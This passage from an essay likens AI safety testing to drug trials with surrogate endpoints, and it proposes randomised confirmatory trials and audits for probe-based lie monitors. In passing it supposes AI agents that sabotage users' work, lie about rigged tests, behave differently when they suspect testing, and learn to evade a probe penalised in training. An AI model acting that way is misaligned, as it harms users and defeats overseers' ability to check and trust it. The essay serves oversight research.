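The worst outcomes may also never appear in a test. CAST could count deaths because about one patient in 30 on placebo died within a year. Suppose an AI agent never sabotages its user's work in 10,000 test tasks. At the usual 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 incidents in ten million uses. A developer can test for milder, more common misbehaviour, such as lying about rigged tests, and hope that it is correlated with the rare kind. But the test result is then also a surrogate, and nobody can validate it until the rare outcome has happened several times.

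Finally, the evidence goes out of date quickly because models are replaced often, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same for decades. Each of the four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) had at least two successors within months. Probes fitted to those base models still worked on reasoning models distilled from them, even though the representations had rotated. Other updates make probes less accurate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points. Even if a probe stays accurate on the next model, that accuracy is only equivalent to a correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients. It doesn't show that penalising the probe's signal in training would still reduce lying,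 because a more capable model might find evasions that its predecessor did not.

### What a confirmatory trial could be

As a compromise modeled on accelerated approval, a company could rely on a signal for a named purpose while it collects direct evidence, provided that it does obtain that evidence. The purpose would need to be as specific as a row in the FDA's table of surrogates. For example, it could specify a particular probe for lies about test results, used as a reward with particular settings in one family of models.

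The trial would compare two models trained from the same checkpoint, one with the signal and one without. Before training, the company would write down how it will measure lying and how large a reduction would count as success. After training, it would first test both models on questions with known answers. Once the models were released, it could randomly assign some users to each and have people check a sample of the answers against what the models had done. This second check would be more informative, because a model is less likely to think it is being tested when it is doing real work. If the model trained with the signal lied as often as the other but scored much better on the probe, the signal would have failed as a surrogate for lying.

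Running every model through such a trial would defeat the point of having a surrogate. But Schultzberg points out that if a company releases whatever scores well and no longer measures the outcome, it can't tell when good scores stop predicting good outcomes. It still tests the doubtful cases, but data from those can look exactly as before. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the approved changes to a full trial. Suppose a company approves 50 model updates a year on their probe scores and audits ten of them, chosen at random. If five of the 50 approvals were mistakes, it has about a 69% chance of auditing at least one of them. Random choice is essential because a team choosing for itself will tend to pick models it already trusts.

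The objection is the cost of a second training run. The company could limit the comparison to the last stage of training, where the signal comes in, or run it on a smaller model, though it would then be less certain that the result transfers. The comparison would also need a deadline, as the FDA learned from companies that kept selling drugs while their trials ran late. The deadline would have to fall within months, or a successor would replace the model before the result is in. Withdrawing a model would be simpler than withdrawing a drug, because the company already has the control model and could move its users to it the same day.
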